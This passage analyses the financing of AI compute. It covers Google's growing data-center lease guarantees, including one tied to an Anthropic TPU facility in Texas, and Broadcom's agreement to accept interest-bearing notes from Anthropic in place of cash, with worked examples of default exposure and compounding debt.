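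Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, described these guarantees as a way for Google to sell TPUs in competition with Nvidia. The guarantees totaled $6.5 billion in September 2025. By 30 September 2026 they had reached $48.0 billion, with another $27.7 billion promised but not yet signed, according to Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*.

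These sums are the most that Google might have to pay if every tenant defaulted. If a tenant paying $100 million a year defaulted with ten years left on its lease, Google could owe $1 billion, but it would have the right to take over the building or sublet it. Subletting it for $70 million a year would reduce Google's loss to $300 million. In June Alphabet recorded a liability of $815 million, less than 2% of the maximum, for guarantees of $43.8 billion.

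Alphabet does not name the tenants, so Anthropic's share of the total is unknown. Quartz (2026) reported one example in Texas, where Google gave limited backing to a $14 billion loan for a data center in which Anthropic plans to install TPUs. In return, Google was expected to get about 20% of the data center and power project.

The guarantees are arguably a better example than the $40 billion of a supplier helping to create its own sales. Anthropic can spend Google's investment on anything, but a guarantee for a building full of TPUs only helps put Google's chips into use. Each guarantee also adds to what Google would lose if Anthropic failed, although Google could use the buildings itself if computing were still scarce.

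### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later, from Anthropic. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes it a quarterly fee, which Anthropic can cover with notes instead of cash. The $42 billion is close to Google's $40 billion, but under the contract Broadcom will never pay out any of it in cash, as Rijo found in the S-1's exhibits.

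The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic used a note to cover $1 billion of rent and left it unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". At that rate, the debt after five years would be about $1.90 billion.

Broadcom's notes fit the definition of circular funding much more closely than Google's investment does, because Anthropic can use them only to pay for Broadcom's equipment. They also let Anthropic run the chips before paying for them, so Broadcom will find out only later whether Anthropic earns enough from its customers to cover the rent.
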